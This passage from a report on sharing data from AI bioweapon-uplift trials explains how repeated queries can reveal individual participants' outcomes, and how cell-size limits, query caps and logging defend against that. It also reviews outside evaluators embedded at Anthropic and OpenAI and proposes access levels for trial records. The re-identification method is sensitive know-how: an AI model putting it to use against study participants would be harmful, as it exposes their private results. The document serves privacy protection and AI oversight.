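and u is 75 points. With only one person, the AI arm's success rate for this pattern must be 0 or 100%. The difference can be 75 points only if that person succeeded, along with one of the four in the control arm. A classmate who knows who in the AI arm had that background now knows how they did.

Rounding the results gives little protection. If the service returned 19 and 20, u could be about 20 points or more, but any positive uplift means that the person in the AI arm succeeded. The analyst could also put 20% of the second target in the rare pattern instead of 2%, which would give u to within 5 points despite the rounding.

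The same method can recover a whole table of uplifts. Three yes/no covariates give eight patterns, each with an unknown uplift, and querying eight sufficiently different targets gives the eight equations needed to solve for them. The queries need not look suspicious, because eight analysts could each submit one for a legitimate reason and later pool their answers.

The data holder also cannot safely publish every participant's covariates and arm, even if the service keeps the outcomes private. Anyone could then calculate each participant's weight for a given target, so every answer from the service would give them an equation whose only unknowns are the participants' outcomes. With enough accurate answers, an intruder could solve for the outcome of any participant with a unique combination of covariates and arm.

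### Limits on queries

The most effective defence is to combine a minimum cell size with fixed categories. The data holder divides the participants once into groups that don't overlap, each with at least five people from each arm, and accepts only targets defined by those groups. Subtracting one result from another then gives a group's uplift, not an individual's. The categories have to be the same for every analyst. If only one graduate was 50 or over, an analyst who could define their own categories could isolate that person by querying all graduates, then graduates under 50, and subtracting.

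But an analyst who sends enough queries can still reconstruct the table of uplifts for the fixed groups. A data holder that is willing to publish that table can do so and doesn't need the service. If it is unwilling, perhaps because the table shows which recruits would be most useful to an attacker, it also has to limit the number of queries or add noise to the answers. A service that adds noise must give the same answer whenever someone repeats a query, because analysts could otherwise average the noise away.

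A limit on queries should apply to the whole study, since analysts could get around individual limits by cooperating. A shared limit is less restrictive than it sounds because uplift changes linearly as the mix of the target population changes. If an analyst knows that the uplift is 9 points when 20% of attackers have laboratory experience and 19 points when 70% do, they can calculate it for any share in between. But one careless user could still exhaust the limit for everyone.

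The service should decide whether to refuse a query using only covariates and earlier queries. If it refused whenever everyone in a group had failed, a refusal would reveal that they had all failed.

The data holder should also log who submitted each target, when, and what answer they received. It can then compare new targets with old ones to block attempts at subtraction, which named accounts also discourage. If the log of targets were published, others would notice if anyone, including the developer, tried 50 sets of attackers and quoted only the most convenient result.

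### Checking that the data holder ran the analysis honestly

An analyst who never sees the records has to trust the answer but can still test it. The simplest test is to submit the study's own mix of participants, which should return the published uplift. In the worked example, a mix of 80% of participants without experience and 20% with it should return an uplift of 9 points.

Another test is to request the uplift for a blend of two mixes. An equal blend of the study's mix and the attackers' mix would be 55% people without experience and 45% people with it, and its uplift should be 14 points, halfway between 9 and 19. If a developer had lowered the answer for the attackers' mix from 19 to 14 and changed nothing else, the answer for the blend would still be 14, but the other two answers would imply 11.5.

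A data holder that altered the records before the first query would pass both tests. A holder could let an auditor check for later changes by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the data. Adding random characters to the file before hashing it would stop people from using the hash to guess the contents. The hash would not show that the file was accurate in the first place.

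The strongest check is for an independent reviewer to compare the records with the original score sheets and rerun a random sample of the logged queries. This requires at least one outsider to see the records.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access for a team from METR and names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as other evaluators. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions.

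According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received Anthropic equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

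Such redactions can be extensive. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that this evidence was redacted, and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Redactions mattered less in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

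Anthropic said it redacted parts of the October assessment to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason would hardly apply to a reweighted uplift estimate, since a competitor would learn nothing from it about how to train a model.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their terms differ, and some would matter for an uplift study:

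- **Unreleased models:** Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Developers often run uplift studies before a release, so a similar term could delay a reweighted figure until after the decision it was meant to inform. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.
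- **Conversations with staff:** Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. An evaluator who had to ask a researcher what "some laboratory experience" meant would need such a confirmation.
- **Redactions:** OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both Apollo and Transluce can say publicly how redactions affected their conclusions.

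Critics say these terms fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

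Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX will soon bring in more outsiders, because they have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The agreement puts into practice a non-binding accord with the White House (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*).

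### Do these programmes cover uplift trial records?

Neither company has announced an assessment that would reweight an uplift trial. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards while models are in training or internal use. OpenAI offers assessors only the materials each assessment needs, including "evaluation data", which could be read to include participant records. METR's access at Anthropic is broader and might extend to such records. What the auditors can examine will depend on contracts that the companies have yet to sign or publish.

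A company may not hold the data. Contractors supplied the participants for Anthropic's 2025 trial on acquiring biological weapons, so an evaluator at Anthropic's offices might find only the scores and have to ask the contractors who the participants were. These programmes don't cover independent trials such as Active Site's unless a developer has a copy of the records.

Evaluators could still request uplift records and report publicly whether they got them, so that a refusal would at least become known. Transluce can request more access during its pilot, and will report publicly what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. Suitable people are already available, since SecureBio, one of Anthropic's evaluators, had researchers on the team that re-examined the Active Site trial.

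An evaluator with the records could invite outside analysts to submit target populations. The evaluator would then run the calculations and publish each result with its standard error and a statement of any redactions. This would work like a query service, except that the evaluator would do the calculations instead of the developer. SecureBio normally reports only overall summary statistics, so that developers can't train their models towards specific tasks. It could continue to withhold results for individual tasks while reporting uplift separately for different kinds of participants.

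The public would have to take the evaluator's word for the result. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. The essay is about the risk of losing control of AI, which there is no settled way to measure. The objection applies less to reweighting, because the evaluator can publish the formula, code and target population and withhold only the records. But the evaluator still has to use judgment in choosing covariates and merging categories, and outsiders can't test other choices.

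Payment also affects how much people will trust the result. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot except computing costs and equipment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluators.

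### What uplift researchers propose

The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed saw disclosure as a question of how much detail to give each audience. One of them, Expert A, recommended that advisory boards of scientific and subject experts independently review information hazards. A study of bioterrorism, for example, might consult national security advisers. Paskov and colleagues also describe tiered access, in which the public gets enough detail to interpret the results and approved people get more.

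Such a board could decide which covariates go into a public table and which analysts can see the full records. It should include someone who understands reweighting, because a biosecurity specialist might correctly judge a table harmless but not notice that it omits the combinations of traits analysts need.

Another proposal is for developers to keep fixed versions of their models and let researchers use them through secure environments. Reweighting doesn't require the model, but an analyst who found that experienced people gained much more than beginners might want to rerun the participants' prompts to find out why.

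Paskov and colleagues also protected their own interview data in ways that would suit transcripts from an uplift study. They kept the raw material on encrypted systems and let only authorised staff see it. They deleted recordings after transcribing them, removed identifying details before sharing transcripts with collaborators, and cleared every published quotation with the person quoted.

### Which data belong at which level

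The assignments below are for a trial of about 150 people. "Controlled access" means that analysts work in a secure environment or, if they have good security of their own, receive the data under a data use agreement. "No release" still allows a government institute or an auditor to inspect the data where they are held.

| Data | Level | Reason | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires, codebook, eligibility rules and analysis code | Public release | They describe no participant, and outsiders can't interpret the results without them | Future applicants could learn which answers will get them into a study |
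| Participants, dropouts and successes in each arm | Public release | Outsiders can use them to check later calculations | In a very small trial, totals can expose individuals |
| Successes in each arm by two or three yes/no covariates, in fixed groups of at least five | Public release | Anyone can reweight for simple descriptions of attackers | A surprising result could tell attackers whom to recruit |
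| Participant records with skills, education, arm, outcome and dropout | Controlled access | Analysts need combinations of traits, but classmates could recognise people | Whoever grants access may favour friendly analysts |
| Step each participant reached | Controlled access | It adds information when few people finish, but shows where each kind of person gets stuck | Papers already publish totals for each step, so secrecy may achieve little |
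| Transcripts and notebooks from harmless tasks | Controlled access, if participants agreed | Outsiders can find scoring errors, as they did in the Active Site trial | Identifying details are hard to remove from free text |
| Attack plans, detailed grading rubrics and transcripts with dangerous advice | No release | Reweighting needs only the scores | Outside analysts can't check whether the scores are right |
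| Sex, ethnicity and exact age of each participant | No release | They make people recognisable, and descriptions of attackers seldom mention them | They may stand in for traits that nobody measured |
| Names, contact details and the key that links them to the records | No release | Reweighting doesn't use them | Outsiders can't ask participants follow-up questions or confirm that they took part |
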